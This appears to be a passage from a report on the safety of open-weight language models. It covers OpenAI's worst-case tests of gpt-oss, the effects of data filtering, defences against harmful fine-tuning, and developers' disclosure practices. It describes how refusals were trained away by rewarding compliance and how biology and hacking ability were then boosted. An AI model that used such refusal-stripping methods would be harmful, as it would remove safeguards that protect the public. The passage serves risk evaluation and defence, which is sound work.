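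Kim and colleagues tested their defence, a penalty on routing changes, on two larger models, Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x22B (141 billion), and it preserved most refusals in both. But whoever fine-tunes the model can leave the penalty out, so it is useful mainly to a company that fine-tunes models for customers. Nguyen and colleagues designed Antibody for the same setting.

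OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters, provides some evidence on filtering at this scale. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the model's training text and roughly halved the text from several other biology collections. To find out whether this had limited the model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way. After training to remove refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology tests.

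This result is much less favourable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but it does not show that filtering stops working in large models, because the experiments differ in more than size. OpenAI kept about half the text in the reduced collections, and o4-mini is a separate model, not an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that success depends on how developers filter the data.

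### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but Wallace and colleagues noted that this describes only the version released. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker far better equipped than anyone in the earlier experiments. This was a skilled team that could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, with the software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

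OpenAI first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while maintaining its scores on general tests. The earlier refusal-removal experiments mostly stopped there, but OpenAI went on to train the model to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on specialist questions and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, the model practised on hacking competition puzzles with access to a computer terminal.

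OpenAI compared the results with o3, its closed reasoning model, which it had already judged below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology comparison and the ordinary version for cybersecurity, where o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

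On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It also scored below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The statement that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is therefore true only of the internal tests.

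Training for cybersecurity improved the model's performance on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Removing refusals made no difference here because the original gpt-oss had not refused any of the cybersecurity tasks.

The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the estimated level of human experts. Counting refusals would have recorded the original zero as a success and missed this ability. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the model refused nothing but had little dangerous ability.

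Before deciding to release gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not bring the model up to that level. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to its decision to release the model.

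The second question applies the objection about other sources by counting only what a release adds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if every developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, small steps can add up to a very dangerous model without any single release looking significant. They therefore recommend judging the absolute level of danger as well.

The tests could also have underestimated what an attacker might achieve. Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small set of training tasks, gave the model only basic tools, and mostly tested harmless skills related to the dangerous ones. An attacker can also keep the published weights and wait for better methods. And o3 is an imperfect standard for an open model, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3 and can withdraw it.

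### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually before publishing the weights. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning.

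A developer may do more than it reports, so these counts measure only disclosure. Some developers disclose very little. Dombrowski and colleagues found in July 2025 that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or any of its other models.

The published fine-tuning results for Kimi K2.5 came from outside researchers in 2026, about three months after Moonshot released the weights and too late to affect that decision. In October, AsiaOne reported that Moonshot had curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model, whose weights it also plans to publish. Limiting what a model can do is more promising than training it to refuse, provided the limit survives fine-tuning.

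OpenAI says a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Casper and 21 co-authors, including staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, also consider such tests necessary. They recommend research on staged release and on ways to trace modified copies as well. Developers do not have to follow any of these recommendations.

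Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

Developers still have no standard procedure for testing a model after fine-tuning. One developer could spend a few dollars on a LoRA run with a few dozen examples, while another could spend a million on the kind of training that OpenAI used. Both could report that they had tested their model against harmful fine-tuning, but only the second would have learned much about what a well-funded attacker could do with it.
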